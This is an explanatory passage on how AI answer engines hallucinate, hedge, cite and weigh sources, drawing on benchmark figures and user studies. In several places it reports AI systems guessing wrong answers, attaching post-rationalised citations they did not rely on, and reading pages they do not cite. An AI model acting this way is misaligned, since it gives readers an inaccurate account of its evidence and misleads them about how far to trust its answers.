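In October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) put the rate at 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol. These rates are for high or maximum reasoning effort, and the setting can matter. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate at medium effort is 4% on the firm's leaderboard, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*.

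A rate of 50% doesn't mean that half of a model's answers are wrong, because the calculation leaves out everything the model got right. The firm also publishes a net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which makes it possible to work out the missing figures (those marked "about"):

| Model | Correct, of all questions | Wrong, of all questions | Hallucination rate |
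|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | about 12% | about 57% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | about 17% | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | about 5% | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | about 2% | 4% |

Claude Fable 5.2 answers the most questions correctly, but when it doesn't have the right answer, it gives a wrong one more often than not. Gemini 4 Argon answers far fewer correctly and almost always declines to answer the rest. Some wrong answers may not be guesses, since a model can recall a fact incorrectly, but the gap between the companies' models shows that frequent guessing isn't inevitable, even though most training rewards it. In 2025, Jackson and colleagues found rates of 81% for GPT-5 and 64% for Grok 4, but those results are harder to compare because the firm has since removed questions that had become too easy.

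These figures measure recall of facts, not how much a model relies on a page it has retrieved. The test gives models no documents and, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, no tools. A model that declines to guess about coal coke could still repeat the first website it finds. It might even rely on the website more, since the *ClashEval* experiment found that models relied more on a document when they were less confident in their own answer. In Germain's test, Gemini repeated his ranking and Claude didn't, which is the opposite of the pattern in this autumn's rates, but that was one question put to earlier versions.

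### How readers interpret doubt

Even when a model has a good estimate of its own accuracy, its answer has to convey that estimate to the reader. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared models' confidence in their answers with people's confidence in those answers. A language model assigns a probability to each possible answer, and on some kinds of question these probabilities track its accuracy reasonably well. Users normally see only the text, not the probabilities.

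Steyvers and colleagues had 301 people in the United States read answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 or GPT-4o, and estimate the probability that each answer was right. They expected most participants to know too little to judge the answers themselves, so the estimates would depend largely on the explanations. They had chosen questions on which the models' confidence ranged from low to high, and the models got only 50–63% of them right. Participants tended to overestimate the models' accuracy when they saw the default explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate.

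The researchers then had the models write explanations that opened with low, medium or high confidence. People's estimates rose with the confidence expressed. When the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people's estimates came closer to that confidence, and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

So careful wording can inform readers when the confidence behind it is accurate. But these models were answering from memory, and their confidence concerned only whether the answer was true. An answer engine can be 98% confident that it read a page correctly even if the page is unreliable. If it matched its wording to that confidence, it would make readers surer of the unreliable page.

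Particular phrases can have very large effects. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an answer after different openings:

| Opening | Relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "While there is some uncertainty, I would guess" | 16% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |

Every rate in the study is a multiple of 4%, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase, so differences of a few points mean nothing. The difference between 4% and 88% is far too large to be chance. People relied on answers with the neutral phrase "I would answer it's" two-thirds of the time, which suggests that they take an answer without a hedge to be fairly confident.

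The chat models in *Relying on the Unreliable* used "I'm not sure" more than three times as often as any other hedge. When "maybe" followed it, almost everyone discarded the answer. That is sensible when a claim has a probability of 0.05, but the single page in the worked example had raised the probability of its claim to 0.5, and a reader who discarded that claim would lose most of the information the page provided.

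Sunnie Kim, Vera Liao and colleagues tested a gentler hedge in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), in a setting closer to an answer engine. Their 404 participants answered medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its replies began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", participants agreed with the engine less often and got more questions right. They seem to have improved because they accepted fewer of its wrong answers, though they still accepted some. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects, which could have been due to chance.

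### Too much doubt

An engine that hedged everything could be perfectly calibrated and still be no use. Take the earlier engine, with 80% of its answers well supported and right 95% of the time, and the other 20% taken from single pages and right half the time. If it states its average, 86%, for all of them, its calibration error is zero, and its Brier score is 0.86 × 0.14, or 0.120. If it states 95% for the first group and 50% for the second, its calibration error is still zero, but the Brier score improves:

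0.8 × 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.088

The Brier score rewards the engine for separating strong answers from weak ones. A developer who trained a model only to sound less certain on average could fix its calibration without helping readers. The models that received the rules in their prompt moved somewhat in this direction.

Routine disclaimers fail for a similar reason. A notice that AI can make mistakes appears under right and wrong answers alike, so its likelihood ratio is 1, and a reader who has seen it once loses nothing by ignoring it afterwards. A hedge that the engine adds only to some answers can carry information, but it carries less as the engine uses it more often. If it appeared on 95% of wrong answers and 90% of right ones, its ratio would be only 1.06. The study by Steyvers and colleagues was too short to show whether people stop noticing even a well-placed hedge after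 months of daily use, since the pay it offered corresponds to at most 40 minutes of work.

The most serious objection is that doubt also costs readers correct answers. Suppose 100 people each receive a different claim from the pages that are right 60% of the time, and that they respond to the wording as people did in *Relying on the Unreliable*, whether or not the claim is true:

| Wording | Rely on a true claim | Rely on a false claim |
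|---|---|---|
| "I'm sure it's" | 53 | 35 |
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 2 | 2 |

The hedge stops about 34 people from believing a false claim and about 50 from believing a true one. It is worthwhile only if believing a false claim does more than about one and a half times as much harm as missing a true one. That is surely the case for a drug dose, particularly if people who doubt the answer then ask a pharmacist, but it may not be for the name of an actor in an old film. A single rule about when to hedge would therefore be wrong for many questions, even if the probabilities were perfect.

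Signals of confidence can also backfire. In a large experiment by Haiwen Li and Sinan Aral, highlighting the AI's level of confidence reduced people's trust in its answers, even where its confidence was high.

### Naming the weakness

A hedge can also tell the reader what is wrong with the evidence. When ProPublica's reporters looked up Brownsville Energy Storage Terminals, an answer engine could have worded the claim about its workforce in at least three ways:

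- The company has more than 850 employees.
- The company may have more than 850 employees, but this is uncertain.
- The company's own website claims more than 850 employees, and no other page found in this search mentions a figure.

The second version is more honest than the first, but a reader can do little with it except believe the claim a bit less. The third explains the doubt, so a reader can take into account that companies like to look big and knows to look for a figure from somebody else.

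Attributing the claim to the website also avoids confusing confidence that the claim is true with confidence that the website makes it. The engine may have no good way to estimate whether the company employs 850 people, but it can be 98% sure that the website says so, and the answer now states only that. This wording doesn't require an estimate of how reliable the website is, but it leaves that judgement to readers, who will sometimes get it wrong.

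Specific wording should also do less damage to trust in well-supported answers. "According to the company register" gives readers a reason to believe that a company exists, and "according to its founder's blog" gives them a reason to be careful, whereas "I'm not sure" reduces trust in both answers. This advantage is still a prediction, because no experiment described here has compared a general hedge with one that names the weakness in the sources. The closest evidence is that coloured highlights helped in the follow-up to the vehicle experiment.

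In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, longer explanations made people more confident whether or not the explanations deserved it, so a hedge at the end of a long paragraph might lower readers' confidence less than the paragraph's length raises it. "Only the company's own site says this" is short enough to sit next to the claim, but it asserts more than the longer version because "only" covers the whole web. If the engine read four pages, its answer can accurately state only that it found no other source, and how much that tells a reader depends on how thoroughly the engine searched.

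## Does naming the source fix it?

An answer engine that can't judge whether a page is right can still attribute the claim, either by linking to the page or by naming it in the sentence. Researchers have good ways of checking whether a cited page contains a claim, but those checks don't show whether the page is credible.

### Checking a citation

Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) gave researchers a standard test in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*. A statement is "attributable to identified sources" if an ordinary listener would agree with the sentence "According to P, s", where s is the statement and P is the part of the source the system points to.

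Their example is the statement that George Harrison was 25 when his album *Wonderwall Music* came out. A Wikipedia paragraph gives February 1943 as his birth date and November 1968 as the album's release date, so a listener who does the subtraction can agree. If the system had replied only "he was 25 years old", the person checking would first have to work out from the conversation who "he" was and what time the reply referred to.

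Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, applied the test in the first audit of this kind. They used two measures:

citation recall = statements fully supported by their own citations ÷ all statements about the world

citation precision = citations that support their statement ÷ all citations

If recall is low, readers can't check much of the answer, and many of the links are no use to them if precision is low. A page that supports only part of a statement still counts towards precision if the cited pages together support the whole statement and none of them does so alone.

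Suppose an answer engine gives this three-sentence answer about fennel:

- "Fennel belongs to the carrot family." Two links follow, to a gardening site and an encyclopedia that both state this.
- "Chewing its seeds after lunch reduces headaches." The link leads to the invented health blog from the earlier illustration.
- "Most people notice a difference within a week." There is no link.

The first sentence passes. The second fails because the blog reported only that the seeds may have reduced headaches in 38 office workers. The third fails because it has no citation. Recall is 1 ÷ 3, or 33%, and precision is 2 ÷ 3, or 67%. If a page hedges its claim, a careful checker can therefore catch an engine that drops the hedge.

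In early 2023, Liu, Zhang and Liang put 1,450 questions to each of four answer engines: Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat. Their 34 annotators found that, on average, citations fully supported 51.5% of the sentences in the answers, ranging from 11.1% for YouChat to 68.7% for Perplexity. An average of 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to. These figures are now out of date. Xu and colleagues found no support for 11% of the claims in AI Overviews in 2026, though they used an easier test, accepting support from any page the Overview cited.

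The 2023 audit also found that engines with more accurate citations got lower ratings for usefulness. The correlation was −0.96, but it comes from only four engines. Liu, Zhang and Liang suspect that copying explains the pattern. When they asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied statements about biological evolution that its sources supported but that didn't answer the question. An engine can improve the accuracy of its citations by staying close to the text of the pages it cites, even if those pages are poor.

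### Full marks for a false answer

Now suppose that an engine answers the hot-dog question in three sentences, each with a link to Germain's post:

- "Thomas Germain is the best hot-dog eater among tech journalists."
- "He competed in the 2026 South Dakota International Hot Dog Championship."
- "He ate seven and a half hot dogs there."

His post supports all three sentences, so recall and precision are both 100%. But Germain had invented the championship.

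To apply the test, a checker puts "According to Germain's website" in front of each sentence, and so approves a more careful sentence than the one the reader saw. The score would have been the same if the engine had written those words itself, so an engine doesn't score higher on these measures for telling readers who made a claim. Neither these measures nor the later audits account for how many pages support a claim.

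Neither team meant the measures to do more than this. Rashkin and colleagues left source quality to other tests. Liu and colleagues wrote that verifiability is meant to let readers check a source and draw their own conclusions, and that it isn't the same as factuality.

The cited pages can also be of poor quality. *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?* (2026) describes an audit by Allaham and Diakopoulos in which about 16% of the sources cited by four answer engines were AI-generated. An AI-generated page may be accurate, but even an inaccurate one can fully support the sentence that cites it.

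### Pages read and pages cited

An engine may read many more pages than it shows. In *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results*, Strauss, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared the pages read with the pages shown for about 14,000 answers from March and April 2025. The answers came from LMArena, a site where people compare two models' replies to the same question.

| Models | Median pages visited | Median pages cited | Answers with no citation |
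|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity's Sonar | 10 | 5 | 11% |
| Google's Gemini | 4 | 0 | 92% |
| OpenAI's GPT-4o | 2 | 2 | 25% |

GPT-4o's apparent match is probably misleading, because its logs seem to list only the pages it cited, and 7% of its citations led to pages missing from the logs. The models also answered through programming interfaces, so people using the companies' own apps may have seen more links.

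Design makes a large difference. One version of Sonar added about 0.19 citations for each extra page it visited, while another added about 0.45. Such differences were much greater among models from the same company than between companies.

Strauss and colleagues are mainly concerned about publishers, who get no credit when an engine uses their pages without a link. For readers, the omission is most serious when the uncited pages contradict the answer, because that is the evidence they most need. If the pages agree with the answer, it has more support than the links suggest.

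Strauss and colleagues propose that engines share a log that lists an identifier and a relevance score for every page they retrieve. Someone who saw a single link could then find out whether the engine had retrieved one page or ten. Software for keeping such logs exists, but the companies would have to agree on a format and be willing to share the logs.

An engine can also cite a page that it didn't use. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation correct if the page supports the statement, and faithful if the model relied on the page. In their experiment, up to 57% of citations weren't faithful. They call this post-rationalisation, meaning that the model was already going to make the statement and attached a page that agreed with it.

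In some systems, the model writes an answer and a separate program then looks for pages that support it. *Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) describes this method and two others. In one, used by Perplexity and ChatGPT's search mode, the model adds citations as it writes. In the other, used by Claude's search mode, the model first selects passages and then writes from them. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025), a survey of the research, found the method of searching after writing in 18% of the 126 studies it classed as using external evidence.

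A page that a program found by looking for agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. Suppose the program goes through ten independent pages of the quality in the worked example and links to one that supports the answer. If the claim is true, at least one page will almost certainly assert it. If the claim is false, the probability that at least one page asserts it is still high:

1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 0.89

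The likelihood ratio is 1 ÷ 0.89, or about 1.12, which raises the probability of the claim from 0.2 to only 0.22. A single page not chosen for its agreement would have raised it to 0.5, but the two links would look the same to the reader.

### How links affect readers

People seldom open links, so much of a link's effect may come from its presence alone. Li and Aral tested this in *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), using a spring 2024 experiment with 4,927 American adults. Participants read Google's AI answers to nine queries, on subjects such as gun control and how often adults need vaccines. They rated each answer's accuracy, believability, bias, completeness and trustworthiness. Li and Aral combined these ratings into a trust score from 1 to 7.

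Links raised trust by 0.09 points. The effect is probably real, since a difference this large appeared only 3% of the time when Li and Aral randomly reshuffled participants among the groups. But it is very small. About 53% of participants who didn't see links trusted the answers less than the average participant who did.

For seven of the queries, Li and Aral also made a version of the answer with one bad link. The link was broken in five of these answers and led to an irrelevant page in the other two. Trust fell by only 0.02 points, which could be chance. Li and Aral conclude that links raise trust even when they are invalid.

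Li and Aral's evidence is better for broken links than for irrelevant ones. Their estimate for irrelevant links is so imprecise that such links could lower trust by more than having links raises it. Irrelevant links are also harder to notice, because a reader has to open the page and read it. Since they replaced only one link per answer, their result doesn't show how people would react if every link were bad.

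In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern when they showed participants a commercial chatbot's replies with zero, one or five citations. Citations raised trust even when they were random. Participants who checked the citations trusted the replies less, though some may have checked because they already had doubts.

In Li and Aral's experiment, green highlighting meant that Google had found content similar to a statement, and orange meant that it had found conflicting content or nothing relevant. This comes close to showing readers how much corroboration a claim has. The highlighting reduced trust by an average of 0.16 points.

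Li and Aral interpret this as a loss of trust whether the AI's confidence is high or low, but no group saw green highlighting alone. Participants saw some answers with both colours and others with only orange, and trust was 0.34 points lower with only orange. If they saw the two versions about equally often, these figures imply the mixed version hardly changed trust and orange alone caused nearly all of the fall.

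That fall isn't necessarily bad, because Li and Aral marked claims in orange when they found conflicting evidence online, and readers should trust such claims less. Readers rated whole answers, so the experiment can't show whether they became more doubtful of the orange sentences in particular.

The way an interface displays its sources may matter as well. He and Liu (2025), in *Not All Transparency Is Equal*, asked 394 Americans to research a controversial topic with a chatbot and write a short essay. One group saw no sources. The others saw them in one of four ways:

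| Display | Average times a participant hovered over a source | Average clicks |
|---|---|---|
| List that opens on request | 3.8 | 0.85 |
| Card that appears when the pointer is on a citation | 5.2 | 0.32 |
| Full list below each reply | 26.7 | Infrequent |
| Sidebar with each source beside its citation | 24.0 | Infrequent |

People hovered far more over the two displays that kept source details in view, but some of that could be the pointer crossing a large card on its way elsewhere. Clicks were rare in every group. People who could preview a source clicked least, perhaps because the preview told them enough.

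The number of citations seemed to change the effect of the two visible displays. With few citations, participants who saw these displays reported learning less than those who saw no sources, but the difference shrank as citations increased. Based on He and Liu's coefficients, the difference would reach zero at roughly 25 citations, or about five per reply if that is the total for a conversation.

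This result is tentative. He and Liu didn't assign the number of citations at random, so it may have depended on the questions people asked. They also tested many effects at once. Of the 48 coefficients they report for people's perceptions of the chatbot, four were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce two or three.

Still, the pattern would be a problem for single-source answers. A display that works well only with many citations gives designers a reason to add links, and 25 links can all lead back to one source. The sidebar also increased participants' agreement with the claims they read about, and this effect did not clearly depend on the number of citations.

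### Other ways to show a source

Suppose a review site ranks an invented payroll program called Tallywick first, and Tallywick pays the site for each sale. An answer engine could present this in several ways:

| Design | What the reader sees | Tested with readers? |
|---|---|---|
| Link at the end | Tallywick is the best payroll software. (link) | Yes, mainly for its effect on trust |
| Source in the sentence | One review site ranks Tallywick first. | Not in these experiments |
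| Note about the source's interest | One review site, which Tallywick pays for each sale, ranks it first. | No, proposed only |
| Prompt to judge | Tallywick is the best payroll software. Who published this ranking, and what do other sites say? | Yes, in a related form |

A link at the end of a sentence usually points to a whole document, which the reader must then search. *LAQuer* (2025) compares this with methods that trace each part of an answer to an exact passage. These methods would save readers time, but an exact link to Germain's ranking would only help them confirm that he wrote it.

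Naming the source in the sentence works even if nobody clicks the link. But readers have to recognize the name, and it has to be the right source. Few people would have learned from "According to Trent Online" that the claim about President Harding probably came from the Ku Klux Klan. To name the Klan, the engine would have had to trace the claim back past the page it found.

The assistant's description of a source can also mislead. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out that the same assistant may make a claim, name the authority for it and describe the evidence. A reader told that a claim comes from "a leading medical site" is relying on the assistant for both the claim and the praise of its source. Tags such as "Highly Cited" have a similar weakness. *From Tool to Teacher* (2026) notes that they rarely explain where they come from, and one might simply mark the page that everyone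 else has copied.

Readers want more than a source's name. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), people discussing how chatbots should show their sources wanted those sources to be credible, and one asked for "three different places, three different sources". Several distrusted links because chatbots had given them invented or inaccessible ones before.

One experiment suggests that a summary of the evidence can help. *Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026) tested provenance density, a score that gives readers a cue to the evidence behind a text. People told true from false better with this score than with no label or a plain label disclosing AI use. If readers rely on such a score, though, its designers have to make sure that copies don't raise it.

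#### Disclosing an interest

A correct citation can hide the fact that a source stands to gain. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Claim-Gated Source-Risk Auditing for Generative Search*, propose a check based on four yes-or-no questions:

- Does the source have a relationship with the subject of the query?
- Does the answer adopt the source's claim?
- Does the relationship affect how readers should interpret the claim?
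- Does the answer disclose it adequately?

An AI answer has left out something important if the answer to the first three questions is yes and the answer to the last is no. An engine would meet those conditions if it repeated as fact the claim on the oil-storage company's website that it has 850 employees. It wouldn't meet them if it repeated the opening hours on a shop's website, because the owner's interest gives no reason to doubt the hours.

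If any of the four questions has no clear answer, the case stays unresolved. A reviewer who finds no payment to a review site therefore can't record the site as independent. Goldman favoured this cautious approach when nobody knows how two sources are related, but it could leave many cases unresolved.

Zhou and colleagues tested their software on all 81 combinations of yes, no and unknown. It gave the intended verdict every time, and it rejected 192 records they had deliberately damaged. This shows the software follows their rules. They haven't tested whether anyone can reliably find such relationships on real websites, or whether disclosing them helps readers.

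#### Prompting readers to judge

A tool can encourage readers to investigate a source instead of describing it for them. In *Can You Tell Me?*, Bink, Risius and colleagues (2026) gave each of 261 people one of three medical questions. One group used ordinary search results. A second also saw an AI Overview that the researchers had instructed to give the wrong answer. A third saw the same kind of Overview and could talk to a chatbot that coached them in checking sources but wouldn't answer the question.

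| Tools | Correct answers | Opened at least one result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary results | 65.9% | 85.2% |
| Results and a wrong AI Overview | 43.2% | 64.2% |
| Results, a wrong AI Overview and the coaching chatbot | 52.2% | 42.4% |

The improvement from 43% to 52% could easily be due to chance. Bink and colleagues write that the group with the chatbot matched the group with ordinary results, because the difference wasn't statistically significant by their strict standard. But the chatbot group's 52% is well below the other group's 66%, and a study of this size can't show that the two groups were equal.

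People may have used the chatbot instead of doing the checking it recommended. They talked to it for about three minutes on average, and fewer than half of those with access to it opened any search result. Many wanted it to answer the question, and one told it, "this isnt helping, if i knew that i wouldnt need you".

The same team then tried short tips that appeared at particular moments, such as when someone had gone 20 seconds without opening a result. In *Seek and You Shall Find* (Bink, Risius and colleagues, 2026), 170 people answered medical questions using ordinary search results, some with the tips and some without. Those with the tips viewed about twice as many results and made 75% more queries, but both groups got 73% of their answers right.

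The pages people choose may be part of the reason. In the chatbot experiment, about twice as many search results answered only "yes" as answered only "no", but 56% of first clicks went to a "yes" result and under 2% to a "no" result. Someone who chooses a second page this way will probably find agreement whether or not the first page was right. The tips might help more beside an AI answer, where readers have less reason to open any page, but Bink and colleagues haven't yet tested them there.

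## Can a system check several independent sources?

Naming the source leaves readers to decide whether to believe it. An answer engine could do some of that work itself by looking for corroboration. Suppose it is about to write that Brownsville Energy Storage Terminals, the company that alarmed ProPublica's reporters, is an incorporated business with more than 850 employees. Checking this would take five steps:

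1. Split the answer into claims. Whether the company is incorporated is one claim, and the size of its workforce is another.
2. Search for other sources on each claim. Say that the official register lists the company and that a business directory also gives the figure of 850.
3. Group the sources that share an origin. If the directory copied the figure from the company's website, the two pages count as one source.
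4. Weigh each group by how reliable it is on that kind of claim. The register is excellent evidence that a company exists, while the company's website is poor evidence of how many people work there.
5. Word each claim to match. The engine can state the incorporation as fact, but it should attribute the workforce figure to the company.

*ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that uses language models to split an answer into single claims and label whether each retrieved page supports, contradicts or is irrelevant to each claim. In 93% of 2,293 test cases, it correctly judged whether the documents disagreed about a claim. Labelling each page separately would also show how many pages support a claim, which the audits of AI Overviews left out.

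### Estimating reliability and truth together

Truth discovery, a family of methods for combining conflicting data, estimates how reliable each source is and which claims are true, without knowing the right answers in advance. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) explains that a source that often provides true information is rated as highly reliable, and information from highly reliable sources is more likely to be accepted as true. Because each estimate depends on the other, a computer can start from a guess and alternate between the two until they stop changing.

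Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, adapted the idea to RAG. Their method puts a set of test questions to each source separately. A language model answers using only that source's pages, or replies "I don't know" if they don't contain the answer. The software discards answers that the pages don't support and treats paraphrases as the same answer. It then works as follows:

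- Give every source a weight of 1.
- For each question, add up the weights of the sources behind each answer, and provisionally accept the answer with the highest total.
- Set each source's reliability, w, to the share of its answers that match the accepted ones, leaving out questions it didn't answer.
- Give each source a new weight, v, and vote again. Repeat until the weights settle.

The formula for the new weight is:

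v = N × w − 1

N is the number of sources, which is also the largest number of different answers they could give to one question. A source that picked at random among N answers would be right one time in N, so its weight would be zero. A source that did worse would get a negative weight, so its support would count against an answer.

Here is an invented case, with four websites about a small town:

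| Question | Site A | Site B | Site C | Site D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year the museum opened | 1986 | 1986 | 1987 | 1989 |
| Year the bridge opened | 1932 | 1932 | 1932 | 1923 |
| Number of libraries | 3 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Height of the church tower (metres) | 41 | 41 | 44 | 48 |
| Year the theatre opened | 1951 | I don't know | 1957 | 1957 |

In the first vote, every site counts equally. The accepted answers are 1986, 1932, 3 and 41, and for the theatre 1957 wins by two sites to one. Comparing each site with these answers gives the new weights:

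| Site | Answers that match | Reliability (w) | New weight (v) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 of 5 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| B | 4 of 4 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| C | 2 of 5 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| D | 2 of 5 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

When the votes on the theatre are counted again, 1951 gets 2.2 and 1957 gets 1.2 (0.6 + 0.6), so the accepted answer changes to 1951. Site A now matches the accepted answers on all five questions and sites C and D on one each, and further rounds change nothing. The software was not given the theatre's opening date. It chose site A's date over the one given by two other sites because site A had agreed with the rest more often on other questions.

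Hwang and colleagues give a similar example, the start date of the eighth season of the television series *Shameless*. Two sources said November 2018 and one said November 2017. A simple majority vote gave 2018, which was wrong. Their method gave 2017, because the two sources that agreed had usually been wrong on other questions.

The researchers had filled those sources with true and false documents themselves. They also tried the method on claims by two politicians and on posts from a news account on X, using Google News to find other sources. The method estimated that 17.5% of one politician's claims were true, compared with 16.5% according to fact-checkers. For the other politician, it estimated 53.9%, compared with 60.6%. It estimated that 66.0% of the posts were true, while the researchers' own checks found 73.8%. These estimates are close, but some of the pages the method found may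 have been fact-checks of the same claims, which would have made the task easier.

### When copies vote

Suppose three more websites copy everything on site C. C's answers now have at least four of the seven votes on each of the five questions, so they win every time. C and its copies each get a reliability of 1 and a weight of 6, while site A's weight falls to 0.4. Further rounds don't correct this. The software needs to group the copies before counting votes, or it will treat their agreement as a sign of accuracy. Google's 2022 check for agreement among high-quality pages would have the same weakness if it didn't group pages by origin.

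For *Truth Finding on the Deep Web* (2015), Li, Dong and colleagues collected stock data from 55 websites and flight data from 38 in 2011. The most common value was right for 90.8% of the stock data they could check and 86.4% of the flight data. Where only 50–60% of the flight sites agreed on a value, that value was right half the time. Copying between sites explained some of the errors. One group of five flight sites shared data that was right 71% of the time, and a group of four shared data that was right 53% of the time. When the researchers kept only one site from each group, the most common value was right for 92.3% of the stock data and 92.7% of the flight data.

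Copying was fairly easy to find there because some sites displayed a partner's logo or used another site's search form. Li and colleagues warn that wrong information about who copied whom can make the results worse.

A language model that reads the pages itself, without any formal vote, can also be swayed by copies. Schuster and colleagues tested 13 open-weight models, which usually picked a side when two records conflicted, and also studied which side they picked. They made 7,440 pairs of records about invented people, buildings, events and other things. The records in each pair differed in one detail, such as a person's date of birth. The researchers measured how much the probability of each answer changed when they named a source for each record. They showed every pair in both orders, because models can favour a record for its position.

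Overall, the 13 models ranked government sources highest, then newspapers, then individuals and social media users. Eleven of them preferred both government sources and newspapers to both individuals and social media users. The models also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. These preferences are a defensible starting point for judging unfamiliar sources, but repetition easily overturned them.

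The researchers gave the models a government record and a conflicting one from a social media user. Showing the user's record twice shifted the models' preference towards it by 30 points on average, enough for all of them to favour it. By the odds calculation, a second copy from the same user should have had no effect. Showing the record under two different users' names shifted their preference by 34 points.

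When the researchers printed the record once, with both users' names above it, the shift was only 6 points, so the models were responding mostly to the repeated text rather than to the number of users who posted it. A 6-point shift may be about right, since two users who post identical records have probably copied, but the size of the shift shouldn't depend on how often the text appears.

Telling the models that repetition shouldn't influence their choice helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Training worked better. Schuster and colleagues trained one small model, Gemma 3 4B, to answer as it would have without the repetition. Together with a prompt to consider credibility, this cut the effect of repetition by up to 79.2%, in a comparison between a government record and one with no named source. In that case, the model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the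 government.

These results come from older models that had to choose among fixed answers without reasoning first, and the records were short tables rather than web pages. Newer models that can reason about where a page came from may do better.

An experiment that included some stronger models had mixed results. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, gave four models news reports containing false claims about invented people. This is how often the models accepted the claims:

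| Model | One report | Three copies | Three copies, with a note that all reprint one story | Three reports in different words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 74% | 34% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 82% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% | 100% |

A model that counted sources correctly would have the same values in the first three columns, but none did. Without the note, the rises for the two Gemini models could be due to chance, though Gemini 2.5 Flash had little room to rise because it already accepted nearly every claim after one report. The note made Gemini 2.5 Pro reject every claim, including true ones, although it had accepted most claims that came in one report. It apparently treated the note as a warning about the story rather than as information about the number of sources.

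A safer design is to remove the copies before the model reads anything. Metales and colleagues simulated a stream of news in which each lie came with ten copies. When phi4 received every report, it accepted 57% of the lies. When it received only one report from each group that the software had identified as copies, it accepted 33%. The share of true claims it accepted fell only from 51% to 50%.

### Finding the common origin

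That improvement depends on how well software can identify copies. Metales and colleagues used a standard method that breaks each article into overlapping runs of five words. It divides the number of runs two articles share by the total number of distinct runs in the pair, and counts the articles as copies if the result is 0.6 or more. In a sample of 200,000 English-language news articles from 2017 to 2019, 18.9% had a near-copy at another outlet. The real share was probably higher, because the sample contained only about 28% of the collection and many copies would have been in the rest.

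The researchers then examined 150 of the matching pairs. In 52, both outlets had run the same news agency story. In another 40, they had the same owner. Other licensed material accounted for 22 pairs and press releases for eight. In one, a site had republished another outlet's article. The other 27 were false matches caused by text such as login pages. The software could avoid most of these by ignoring lines that appeared in many articles.

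The method caught 92% of copies that the researchers had edited lightly, as a newspaper might. It caught none of the 600 copies that three language models had rewritten, and anyone with a chatbot can produce copies like these.

Names and numbers are harder to disguise, because a rewrite usually keeps them, while a reporter who has done separate work usually finds some new ones. The researchers therefore compared the names, dates, figures and quotations in two reports:

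novelty = items found only in the later report ÷ all items in the later report

A report with ten such items, two of them new, has a novelty of 0.2. The researchers counted any report below 0.4 as a copy. This test caught 81–91% of the rewrites, depending on the model that wrote them, and wrongly flagged one of 100 independent reports. When the researchers told phi4 to add invented details to make its copies look like original reporting, the test still caught 74% of them.

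But it caught only 17% of real articles in which journalists had reworked the same agency story or press release. Journalists often add original reporting, such as names and figures, so an article can look new even when its central claim comes straight from the press release. These copies are also the most likely to fool a careful reader.

Even a few missed copies can defeat a rule that counts sources. If software catches each copy with probability 0.92, and someone publishes a lie with ten copies, the chance that it misses at least one is:

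1 − 0.92¹⁰ = 0.57

The missed copy looks like a second source, so a rule that accepted any claim with two separate sources would accept 57% of such lies, and 81% if the liar made 20 copies.

*Beyond Representational Similarity* (2026) takes another approach, developed for detecting plagiarism. It measures how much easier a text is for a language model to predict once the model has seen the suspected source. On a test of heavily reworded text, the method's F1 score was 0.94 out of 1. F1 combines the share of copies a method finds with the share of its accusations that are right. The method might do less well on news, because two independent reports of one event share many facts, so seeing one would also help a model predict the other.

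Some sources share an origin that their text doesn't reveal. If Germain had persuaded a friend to write her own account of watching him win the hot-dog contest, the two pages would have had different details and no common wording. Metales and colleagues call this collusion, and none of their tests detects it.

AI-written pages also make it harder to check independent sources. *Synthetic Sources?* (Allaham and Diakopoulos, 2026) estimated that about 16% of the pages cited in AI answers to 712 questions about politics, health and the environment were AI-generated. The share was highest for Copilot (27.8%) and lowest for ChatGPT (7.3%). In a test, the detection tool did not flag any of 200 human-written texts as AI-generated, but it missed 31% of articles from sites that journalists had identified as AI-made, so the real share may be higher. The researchers checked 200 of the pages and found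 no notice disclosing the use of AI.

A reader can't tell what an AI-written page was based on. The page may be a rewrite of another page in the same search results. Two AI-written pages could also share an error without either copying the other, if the same model generated both without using sources.

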